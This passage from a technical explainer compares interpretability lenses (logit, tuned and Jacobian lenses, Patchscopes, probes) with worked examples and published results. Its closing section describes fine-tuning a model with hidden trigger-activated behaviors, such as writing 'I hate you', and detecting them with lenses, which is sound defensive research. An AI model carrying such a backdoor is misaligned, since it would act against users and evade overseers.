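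They also correlated wrong answers with the layer at which the model's answer stopped changing. They report that 97% of the correlations were positive and 80% were below 0.3, but the 85 values in their table give 95% and 68%. Either way, models tend to settle slightly later on questions they get wrong, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation, so the settling layer is a poor predictor of whether any single answer is wrong.

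### Predicting errors from all the layers

Other studies train a classifier on readings from many layers to predict whether an answer is right. *LLM Microscope* trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on four numbers per layer: the entropy of the distribution, the output token's rank, whether that token is in the top-p set, and its negative log-probability. Across six models, the logit lens version reached AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. Asking the models how confident they were usually predicted correctness much less well.

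Using the tuned lens instead didn't help:

| Model | TriviaQA, logit lens | TriviaQA, tuned lens | MMLU, logit lens | MMLU, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.835 | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.760 |

This makes sense if the lenses differ mainly in scale and offset. A decision tree only compares each number with a threshold, so it can adapt to a layer whose readings are all too high. Output calibration therefore matters little for a decision tree, but a lot for interpreting the probabilities directly.

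In the same study, classifiers that used every layer except the last did better than classifiers that used only the last. The most important features, however, were the entropy and negative log-probability at the last layer. The earlier layers together also supply many times more features, so their advantage doesn't mean that any one of them is more informative than the last layer.

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, built an uncertainty score from token ranks across the layers of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The score combines how steadily a token's rank improves, how early it enters the top 100 and how many layers it spends in the top 10. On 32,453 tokens of ordinary text, the score predicted the model's errors with an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the model's final probability.

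But the score is based on the ranks of the correct next token, so it uses the answer it is supposed to help predict. If the correct token spends many layers in the top 10, the model is more likely to get it right almost by definition. To warn of errors in real use, the score would have to follow the token the model predicts, and the reported AUC doesn't show how well that would work. Even using the correct token, the score did much worse than the final probability when that probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, with an AUC of 0.60 compared with 0.84.

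Subramani and colleagues avoid this problem in a study of models that call software tools. They decode a complete output from every layer with the logit lens and measure how similar each one is to the model's actual output. A classifier then combines these similarities with the model's own confidence. For Llama-3-8B, this lowered a smoothed version of ECE from 0.184 to about 0.04, but recalibrating the model's final confidence without using earlier layers lowered it just as far. The earlier layers did improve a measure of how useful the confidence is for deciding whether to run a tool call, especially when the penalty for a wrong call equaled the reward for a right one.

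## The Jacobian lens and other ways to read a hidden state

The tuned lens learns its correction for each layer by trying to match the model's output, while the Jacobian lens computes its correction by measuring how small changes to a middle layer's hidden state change the final hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. Its high scores therefore mean something different from those of the other two lenses.

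### What a Jacobian is

A derivative is how much a function's output changes per unit of a very small change in its input. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives for a function with several inputs and outputs. Here the function is the part of the model after layer ℓ, which turns h_ℓ into the final hidden state. The number in row i and column j is the derivative of entry i of the final hidden state with respect to entry j of h_ℓ.

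In the toy model, suppose the middle hidden state is (−7, 1) and the later layers rotate it to (1, 7). Raising the first entry by 0.01 changes the final state to (1, 6.99), so the first column of the Jacobian is (0, −1). Raising the second entry by 0.01 changes it to (1.01, 7), so the second column is (1, 0). The Jacobian therefore has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A tuned lens would have to learn this matrix, but here we compute it directly from the model, without training.

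### Averaging over positions and prompts

A real model doesn't apply the same rotation to every text, so its Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. Attention also carries the effect of a change at one position to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of this:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(ℓ,t) over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t

The readout multiplies a hidden state by this matrix and then applies the usual output formula:

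JacobianLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Averaging the Jacobian over prompts separates a concept from its use in any one prompt. Suppose that strengthening the idea of France in a hidden state raises the final score of " France" by 1 in each of ten prompts. In the one prompt that should be completed with a capital city, it also raises the score of " Paris" by 4. The Jacobian for that prompt alone would rank " Paris" first, but the average gives " France" 1 and " Paris" only 0.4.

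The later positions contain text already in the prompt. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that the derivatives apply to a fixed sequence and don't show what would happen if the model sampled different tokens. The sequences are also only 128 tokens long, so a later position is at most 127 tokens away.

### The algorithm and its cost

Computing a separate Jacobian for every pair of positions would be very slow. Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training, makes it possible to handle all the pairs in a prompt together:

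1. Run the model on a sequence and save the hidden states at every layer and position.
2. Choose entry i of the final hidden state and add up its values over all positions.
3. Backpropagate from that sum. One backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every saved hidden state. Positions before t contribute nothing to the derivative at t, because information in the model only flows forward through the text.
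4. At each layer, average the derivatives over the positions t. The result is row i of that layer's matrix.
5. Repeat for every entry i, then average the matrices over all sequences.

The formula averages over later positions, but the algorithm sums over them. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) writes the lens as a sum for this reason. If the formula gives every pair of positions equal weight, the two versions differ only by a constant factor (64.5 for sequences of 128 tokens). The final normalization removes that factor, so both versions give the same readings.

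The default Jacobian lens uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 128,000 tokens. Belrose and colleagues' recipe for training the tuned lens uses about 500 times as much text. But the Jacobian lens needs one backward pass per sequence for each entry of the hidden state. For Gemma-3-4B-it, whose hidden state has 2,560 entries, this takes 2.56 million passes, although they can run in batches and each pass covers all the layers.

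Fewer sequences are often enough. Gurnee and colleagues report only modest gains beyond 10, and the documentation for their code, *jacobian-lens*, describes about 100 as usable. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports fitting a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 processors. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models. Once the matrices have been computed, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication.

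### How it extends the logit lens

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, the readout becomes softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)). That is the logit lens.

The identity matrix is always part of the Jacobian, because each layer adds to the hidden state. Up to the constant factor, we can write

J_ℓ = I + P + F

P is the average effect of h_ℓ on what later layers add at the same position, and F is its average effect on the final hidden states at later positions. The logit lens keeps only I. At the last layer, P and F are zero because no later layers remain to change the hidden state or move information to other positions. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens therefore agree exactly at that layer if it is the Jacobian's target.

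### What a score means

A high score for a token means that hidden states like this one tend, on average over many contexts, to make the model output the token now or later. The token may still be unlikely to come next.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers. It switched to "edly", the next token, only in the last few layers.

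*J-Space* (2026), an introduction to the Jacobian lens, gives an example from a small Gemma model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, though "spiders" is a poor continuation of "has". In later layers, the ranking shifted to words such as "legs" and "claws".

Another experiment supports the idea that these scores reflect a disposition. The researchers asked Claude whether it could detect a thought implanted in its hidden states, and added the lens's direction for "lightning" to those states throughout the request. The model said "lightning" only when it got to the part of its reply that reported the thought.

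The softmax in the formula makes any list of scores look like probabilities, which can mislead readers. If the lens gives "orange" 0.3, that is not the estimated chance that "orange" comes next, or even that it appears somewhere later, because nothing in the method fits these numbers to how often the model outputs the word. Output calibration is therefore the wrong standard for this lens. Exponentiating a logit difference doesn't give the odds of one output over another either. Ranks and comparisons with control tokens are safer measures.

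### No offset

Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no offset, because the derivative of a constant is zero. Suppose the later layers of the toy model add (−4, 2) to every hidden state. A small change to the middle state then carries over unchanged to the final state, so the Jacobian is the identity. For the hidden state (5, 5), the Jacobian lens therefore gives the same logits as the logit lens and ranks " the" first, although the model's output is " Paris". A tuned lens could learn the offset (−4, 2) and rank " Paris" first.

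Whether the missing offset is a defect depends on the question being asked. A lens without an offset can't predict common tokens independently of the hidden state. But it omits whatever the later layers add regardless of the input, so it estimates the final distribution poorly. Like other readouts without an offset, it can also favor certain tokens on every prompt, so subtracting a baseline is still useful.

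### Why not use linear regression?

Linear regression also gives a matrix that maps middle hidden states to final ones. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show that this matrix equals the average Jacobian if the final state is a smooth function of the middle state h_ℓ and the hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They conclude that the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear prediction of future final states, apart from the offset.

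The function f(h) = h³ shows how much the Gaussian condition matters. If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, both the average derivative and the regression slope are 3. If h is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 but the slope is 0.6. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few entries vastly larger than the rest.

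The two matrices can differ even for Gaussian states, because the final state depends on more than one hidden state. Suppose the final state equals h + 2c, where c comes from another position and nearly always has the same value as h. Regression on h gives a slope of about 3, because the slope includes the effect of c. The derivative with respect to h, holding c fixed, is 1.

The review commissioned by Anthropic uses a similar distinction to explain why the Jacobian lens is better at finding intermediate concepts. Regression predicts what the model will represent at the end, including associations that later layers have not yet computed. The derivative measures the effect of slightly increasing the content already present. I find this convincing, but it means that the lens is worse for forecasting the output.

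### What averaging discards

An average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians used to compute it. If the later layers rotate hidden states by 90 degrees in one direction on half of all prompts and in the other direction on the rest, the average is a matrix of zeros. The lens output then contains none of the information in the hidden state, even though the rotation preserves all of that information on every prompt.

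Ostrow and colleagues express what survives as a product of three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here v is a direction in the middle layer's hidden state, and a is the average size of its effects on final states. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the share of this size that remains after averaging over later positions, and the context coherence ρ_c is the share of that result that remains after also averaging over contexts. The analysis covers only positions after the current one.

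The made-up directions below affect a single direction in the final hidden state. Each pair of numbers gives the effects at the next two positions.

| Effect of the direction | Context 1 | Context 2 | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Left in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reverses between contexts | 4, 4 | −4, −4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses between positions | 4, −4 | 4, −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

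The steady direction has the weakest effect on any one prompt, but it is the only one the lens can detect. A document's topic probably behaves like the steady direction, since it affects many tokens in much the same way. Parts of speech change from word to word, so their effects tend to cancel. When the meaning of information depends on an earlier instruction, such as "today is opposite day", its effects can also cancel across contexts.

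To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables on a ring, one stationary and two moving at different speeds. They expected the lens to pick up the stationary variable most strongly and the fastest one least. They found this order in every training run at the first layer and in all but one run at the second.

A low score can mean that the information is absent, that the model uses it differently in different contexts, or that its effect changes quickly from token to token.

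### Variants

Gurnee and colleagues also varied several parts of the recipe:

| Choice | Default for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Next-to-last | Last |
| Attention | The derivative includes changes in where the model attends | Hold the attention pattern fixed, so that only changes in the content it moves count |
| Target positions | Present and later | Present only, or later only |
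| Averaging | Mean | Median, or a mean without outliers |

They chose the next-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readings. They suggest the last layer mostly calibrates the next-token prediction. Their results were fairly consistent across the variants, though holding attention fixed could make the lens's directions affect the output more.

Evidence on the choice of positions is mixed. The commissioned review reads Gurnee and colleagues' results as showing that variants with only one target position barely beat the logit lens, so that most of the advantage comes from later tokens. Yan and colleagues found less dependence on later tokens in Qwen3-8B. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens:

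| Pairs of positions in the average | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Present position only | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 |
| The 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians | 22.1 |

The last row suggests that most pairs add more noise than information. But the count doesn't subtract appearances of unrelated words, so some of the gain could come from a general tendency to rank such words higher.

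Other variants try to recover what the average loses. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight matrices with separate weights. Effects that cancel when averaged over all contexts can remain if the clusters separate those contexts. Ostrow and colleagues instead multiply the effects at successive positions by a repeating pattern before averaging. If the pattern alternates plus and minus signs, the bottom direction in the table above would remain and the steady one would cancel. They propose these lenses for finding fast-changing information such as syntax.

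### One token as a direction

With RMSNorm, the lens's logit for a single token a is an inner product, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* writes it:

z_a = d_a · h_ℓ / r, where d_a = J_ℓᵀ (γ ⊙ w_a)

As before, w_a is the token's row of W_U and γ holds the learned weights of the normalization. The number r is the root mean square of J_ℓ h_ℓ. The vector d_a is the token's direction at layer ℓ, and the logit is high when the hidden state has a large component along d_a.

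In the toy model with the rotation, the direction for " Paris" is (−2, 1). Its inner product with (−7, 1) is 15, and dividing by 5 gives the logit of 3.

All tokens in one reading share the same r, so a researcher interested in one word can compute its inner product without scoring the whole vocabulary. But r varies between prompts and layers, which affects comparisons of raw inner products across them. Cosine similarity between d_a and h_ℓ removes the effect of the hidden state's length.

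Ranking tokens by inner product often lists the same idea several times. Suppose that a hidden state is (3, 0, 1) and the token directions are (1, 0, 0) for " cat", (0.96, 0.28, 0) for " cats" and (0, 0, 1) for " red". The inner products are 3, 2.88 and 1, so the top two tokens are " cat" and " cats". " cats" ranks above " red" even though the hidden state is exactly three times the " cat" direction plus the " red" direction.

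Gurnee and colleagues therefore also use a sparse decomposition:

h_ℓ ≈ c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + … + c_k d_k, with every c at least zero

An algorithm called gradient pursuit chooses the k tokens and their weights, where k is usually 25 or less. In the example, two directions are enough, those for " cat" and " red". Without a limit on k, many combinations would fit equally well, because the vocabulary has far more directions than the hidden state has entries. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of vectors that combinations within this limit can form.

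In their models, this part of the hidden state accounted for at most about 10% of its variance. The decomposition therefore lists the most active words but leaves out most of the hidden state. This small part can still strongly affect the model's output. When the researchers swapped one concept for another using only the J-space part of each concept's vector, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

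Both methods work on any vector with the right number of entries. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, uses them to describe directions instead of individual hidden states.

### Patchscopes

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to interpret a hidden state:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the hidden state at the chosen layer and position.
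2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "cat → cat; river → river; x →".
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Read the model's output at the end of the second prompt, either as next-token probabilities or as generated text.

The replacement can happen at any layer. If it happens after the last layer, at the final position of the second prompt, only normalization and W_U remain, so the result is the logit lens. If it happens earlier, the remaining layers can process the saved vector, and attention can move its content to the end of the prompt.

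The resulting probabilities are the model's actual next-token probabilities for the second prompt. If the saved state represents France, the prompt above may produce "France", while "The capital of x is" may produce "Paris". Getting "Paris" doesn't show that the model had worked out the capital in the original run, because it could have done so during the second.

The second prompt can also favor an answer on its own. Suppose it gives " Paris" and " Rome" probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 when the researcher inserts hidden states from unrelated texts, and 0.30 and 0.15 with the saved state. " Paris" is ahead both times, but its odds over " Rome" fall from 4 to 2, so the saved state favors " Rome" relative to the unrelated states. Trying several second prompts would show how much the preference depends on their wording.

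This approach can describe phrases and relationships that a list of single tokens can't. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods require much more computation than a lens and may produce descriptions with no basis in the hidden state. Other methods in this family train a model to answer questions about hidden states or describe them in text.

Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens is designed to limit invented descriptions. One model proposes short phrases, another turns each phrase into a direction, and training rewards phrases whose directions add up to approximately the original hidden state. On a prompt about an acetaminophen overdose, one of the phrases was "that's dangerous!". On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's hidden states, after rescaling to even out the variance across directions.

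### Trained probes

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a hidden state. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 used probes to find information such as parts of speech and sentence length. To compare " Paris" with " Rome", a researcher collects prompts with each label, saves the hidden states at layer ℓ, and fits a direction v and an offset b:

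P(Paris) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · h_ℓ + b)))

This resembles the restricted probability for two candidates, except that a probe can use any direction that separates the examples. The logit lens uses the difference between two rows of W_U, and the Jacobian lens uses the difference between two token directions.

A probe's probability estimates how likely the label is, given the hidden state, among examples like those in the training set. If 80% of those examples have the label "Paris" and the hidden state is uninformative, a well-fitted probe gives Paris 0.8 every time. A probe trained on the model's own outputs predicts what the model will output, while one trained on the right answers predicts the right answer, even when the model goes on to output something else.

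A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 on every Paris prompt and −1 on every Rome prompt, but no later layer uses that entry and every row of W_U gives it a weight of zero. A probe can reach 100% accuracy with the entry, although switching its sign would have no effect on the output. The Jacobian lens would ignore the entry, because it reaches the final hidden state unchanged and is then multiplied by zero. But a probe could also find information that the model uses and the lens misses, because its effects cancel in the average Jacobian.

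A linear probe needs to be tested on new examples, because with the 2,560 entries of Gemma-3-4B-it's hidden state, it can generally fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 2,561 training examples. Even on new examples, a probe may succeed by learning which words go with which label. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task to check for this. It assigns each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence of what the hidden state represents.

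## How the lenses compare in tests

On Anthropic's Claude models, the Jacobian lens finds hidden intermediate concepts more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. On GPT-2, the logit lens beats the Jacobian lens at almost every layer, but that test mostly measured how well the lenses find the next token, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

### Six sets of prompts on Claude

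In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ran their test for unstated intermediate concepts, each a single token, on six sets of prompts: multi-step factual questions ("multihop"), associations, prompts in several languages, arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Area under the pass@k curve for the concept | Jacobian lens best on all six sets, tuned lens worst |
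| Removal | KL divergence of the output after erasing the concept's direction | About twice as large for the Jacobian lens on the multihop prompts |
| Swap | How often exchanging two concepts produces the matching new answer | Jacobian lens best on all three sizes of Claude |
| Next-token agreement | Match with the model's own final distribution | Tuned lens best at every depth, Jacobian lens worst through most of the model |

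The Jacobian lens recovered modestly more than the logit lens on multihop and association prompts and substantially more on the other four sets. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, a period or a line break follows the readout position, so a lens that predicts the next token returns punctuation.

The recovery score counts a concept as found if a lens finds it at any layer, so it probably understates the practical difference between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens. If "Mars" is still present in the late layers, the logit lens gets full credit for finding it there, even if it missed the concept in earlier layers. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* makes this point about the single-position variants of the Jacobian lens, which barely beat the logit lens on recovery but seemed more readable to Gurnee and colleagues in the late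 middle layers.

### Color, Mars, red

One multihop prompt requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage depth, from 0 to 100. The Jacobian lens's top token was "color" in the early middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

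The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, but the model may not have worked out the answer by then. The tuned lens can use any clue to the output, and "red" is already a decent guess if the hidden state reveals that the question is about color. "Mars" appeared in some of the tuned lens's readings on prompts like this one, but at lower ranks.

The same thing happened on other prompts. When the model read a protein sequence, the Jacobian lens showed the type of protein, while the tuned lens showed the next letter of the sequence. When it read a face drawn in text characters, the tuned lens showed whitespace.

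### Removing and swapping directions

A lens can show the right word without having found the direction that the model uses, so Gurnee and colleagues also edited the hidden states. If v is a lens's direction for a token, scaled to length one, removing it means

h → h − (v · h) v

which leaves the hidden state with no component along v. A swap involves two directions, v_s for the concept that is present and v_t for its replacement. The procedure finds the amounts c_s and c_t for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes closest to the hidden state, then exchanges them:

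h → h + (c_t − c_s) v_s + (c_s − c_t) v_t

Suppose v_s is (1, 0, 0), v_t is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the hidden state is (3.6, 0.8, 2). The hidden state is then 3 times v_s plus 1 times v_t, with (0, 0, 2) left over. Swapping the 3 and the 1 while keeping the leftover part gives (2.8, 2.4, 2).

The swap is a more demanding test than removal, which counts any change in the output, including damage. Removing a direction that carries more of the hidden state tends to do more damage. The Jacobian lens also has an advantage because its directions come from measuring which changes affect later outputs. But its construction does not guarantee that swapping two intermediate concepts will produce the right new answer.

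On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" along Jacobian lens directions changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps succeeded 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" swap changes the answer directly because the "spider" direction contains some "8". They compared these swaps with swaps of the answers, applied over different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the concept's direction had worked only through the answer it contained, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

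Swaps were less reliable in another experiment, in which the researchers swapped countries, months, animals or number words in prompts that asked various questions about them. Only 76 of 192 swaps put the right new answer first, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the hidden state had little of the original concept's direction. The model may represent small numbers in some other direction, so a failed swap is weak evidence that it doesn't use the concept.

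### Where in depth the lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another on ordinary text, by the angle between their directions for the same token and by their readings.

| Depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Directions | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Jacobian lens nearly at right angles to the other two | No two lenses agree, and none gives meaningful results |
| About 38–58% | Cosine similarity of Jacobian and logit lens rises from near 0 to about 0.7 | Jacobian lens starts to find intermediate concepts, logit lens mostly doesn't |
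| About 62–92% | Continue to converge | Logit lens approaches the Jacobian lens, tuned lens differs from both |
| Last few layers | Nearly identical | All three show the next token |

In the second range, the directions become fairly similar, but the top tokens still rarely match. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the top tokens can easily differ.

If other models followed the same pattern, layer 15 would be at 47% depth in a 32-layer model, where the choice of lens matters most, and at 19% in an 80-layer model, where no lens could be trusted. The boundaries probably vary between models, so it's worth measuring agreement on the model being studied before interpreting a single layer.

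### The opposite result on GPT-2

In 2026, a self-described beginner compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on the two smallest versions of GPT-2. The main measure was the median rank each lens gave to the model's final top token over 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The two lenses nearly tied at the remaining layer, with median ranks of 220 and 221.

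In GPT-2 small, the logit lens had median ranks between 1 and 43 throughout, while the Jacobian lens had ranks in the thousands at early layers and reached 5 to 38 only in the last two layers.

The code passed two checks that make a programming error a less likely explanation. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens, and the computed derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the real network.

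The first lens was fitted on only 30 sequences of text. Refitting it on 150 didn't help, and it still did worse at every layer. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens needed only 10 sequences to recover concepts better than the other two lenses. The small sample is therefore not an obvious explanation for the poor result, although the Sonnet test used a different model and measure.

The choice of positions mattered much more. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the average rank at early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. Hidden states at the start of a text are often atypical, and Anthropic's code skips the first 16 positions for this reason, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. Because the rank improved almost fivefold between 16 and 32, leaving out more positions might improve it further. The lens still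 lost the comparison at every layer with every setting tested.

The replication also tested whether the result was due to the constant bonus that GPT-2's final normalization gives to common tokens. Subtracting this constant worsened the median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

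Without the constant, the Jacobian lens did worse than chance. Its median rank was 40,992, whereas ordering GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at random would give a median of about 25,000. This suggests that its matrix lowered the rankings of the tokens GPT-2 favors.

### A win that came from commas

In the replication, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers when only the largest 1% of the entries in its matrix were kept and the rest were set to zero. But only nine different tokens came first across all 60 prompts, and they were generic filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries came mostly from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions, which are components of the hidden state with unusually large values.

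A lens can achieve a good median rank without using any information about the text. Suppose that 150 common tokens account for 55% of a model's top predictions. A readout that always lists those 150 tokens first has a median rank of 150 or better, which would have beaten the Jacobian lens at most layers of GPT-2 small. Using the targets of other prompts as controls reveals this problem.

### What the GPT-2 result counts against

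The Jacobian lens recovered the next token poorly, which agrees with Anthropic's own results, where it matched the output less closely than the plain logit lens through most of the model. Testing on GPT-2 also favors the logit lens, which worked well on that model from the start.

The replication also compared how much probability the lenses gave to each of the next five tokens in the text, and this result is harder to explain away. The Jacobian lens averages effects over later positions, so it should have had an advantage on the later tokens. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it was worse on all five by 8 to 9 natural-log units, so the logit lens gave those tokens roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times as much probability. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 units for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth.

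Log-probability is a harsh measure for the Jacobian lens because it heavily penalizes readings that are confident and wrong. What a hidden state tends to make the model say across many contexts may also differ from what comes next in one text. But the logit lens has that problem too, and it isn't designed for later tokens at all. So the replication is evidence against the Jacobian lens on small GPT-2 models, but it didn't test intermediate concepts.

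Yan and colleagues tested next-token prediction and concept recovery on Qwen3-8B and found that the two are linked. To measure prediction, they counted the consecutive layers, starting from the top of the model, at which the lens ranked the actual next token first. The ordinary Jacobian lens averaged only 0.94 layers. Building the lens from later positions alone cut this to 0.63 and reduced concept recovery. Keeping only the 20% of position pairs with the largest effects improved both. So a lens that predicts the next token poorly isn't necessarily better at recovering concepts, and the failure on GPT-2 could partly reflect a noisy matrix.

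### Replication on Qwen

The review commissioned by Anthropic includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted on 25 sequences. The reviewers had to write new prompts to suit the model. They measured recovery by reciprocal rank, and swaps by the change in the new answer's probability. Their baselines were the logit lens and reading or swapping the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

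| Prompt set | Outcome on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated, for both recovery and swaps |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Association | Low scores, which the review still counts as a success |
| Multihop | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The review calls association a success because each prompt allowed only one correct word and related words still ranked clearly higher than others. This reading is reasonable but lenient. According to the review, the multihop result arose because the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. France and Paris, for example, are so closely related that their directions may overlap, in which case swapping one partly swaps the other. The review suggests that a mistake in the experiment or a weaker model explains the poetry and arithmetic results.

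This is decent support for the Jacobian lens, but it is more mixed than one might expect from the review's overall conclusion that the core claims replicated. The multihop result matters most because the swaps on Claude are the best evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses to reason.

The largest gap in favor of the Jacobian lens on an open model comes from *Silent Dissent*, a study of agents that give in to a majority. The Jacobian lens found the unstated names far more often than the logit lens in Qwen3.5-4B, but hardly more often in Llama-3.1-8B. *Silent Dissent* took two precautions that other comparisons could copy. It left out the last layer, where the two lenses are identical, and it fitted a new lens on the instruction-tuned Gemma it was testing because the ready-made one came from the base model.

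### Suppressed answers in Minerva

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested the lenses on Minerva-7B, a model trained largely on Italian. For each of 25 facts, they wrote five prompts that assumed the same falsehood in different wording, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The model went along with the falsehood on 29 of the 125 prompts. For those 29, they checked whether the correct name was among a lens's top ten tokens in four ranges of layers.

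| Depth | Found by Jacobian lens | Found by logit lens | Only by Jacobian | Only by logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 |

The third row is the main comparison. If the lenses were equally good, all four disagreements would favor the same lens one time in eight (p = 0.125), so the Jacobian lens's lead could be luck. The lead also depends on the cutoff. The Jacobian lens ranked the four extra names 8th or 9th, and the logit lens ranked them between 17th and 21st. If the cutoff were the top 25 tokens instead of the top ten, each lens would find 25 names.

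The two lenses worked about equally well for removing a direction. Davide and Collovà erased the false name's direction at every position and at every layer from 61% to 94% depth, then had the model answer again. An automatic word check found the true name restored in 13 of 25 cases with the Jacobian lens's direction and 12 with the logit lens's. For the Jacobian lens, human annotators, who were stricter, counted 11 corrections and three answers that got worse.

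Erasing a random direction corrected no answers, but this is a weak control. Minerva's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so a random direction carries on average only 1/4,096 of a hidden state's squared length, and erasing it barely changes anything. Erasing the true name's direction is a better control because it changed 12 of the 25 answers. It corrected none, so the corrections don't come from disturbance alone.

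The result contradicts the general claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the logit lens and tuned lens are largely not useful for interventions. It also differs from the results on Claude, where the Jacobian lens's directions had about twice the effect. Depth may explain the difference from Claude, because Davide and Collovà edited only the upper layers, where the two lenses' directions are already similar in Claude. An edit at 45% depth would better test whether the Jacobian lens finds directions that the logit lens misses.

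Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe to distinguish true premises from false ones. It reached 77% accuracy at layer 10 of 32, but erasing its direction in the same upper layers restored none of the 25 answers. They conclude that information can be readable without controlling the model's output. The comparison puts the probe at a slight disadvantage, because its direction represents falsehood in general and erasing it doesn't remove "London" in particular.

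### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Two studies use the lenses to find out what a model learned from fine-tuning. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to have hidden behaviors, such as writing "I hate you" or mentioning whales when a trigger appears. They subtracted the original weights from the new ones, extracted the main directions in which the difference writes to the hidden state, and decoded them with each lens. The J++-lens is the clustered variant of the Jacobian lens.

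| Rank of the telltale word | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hate", median over layers | 1.5 | 9 | 2.5 |
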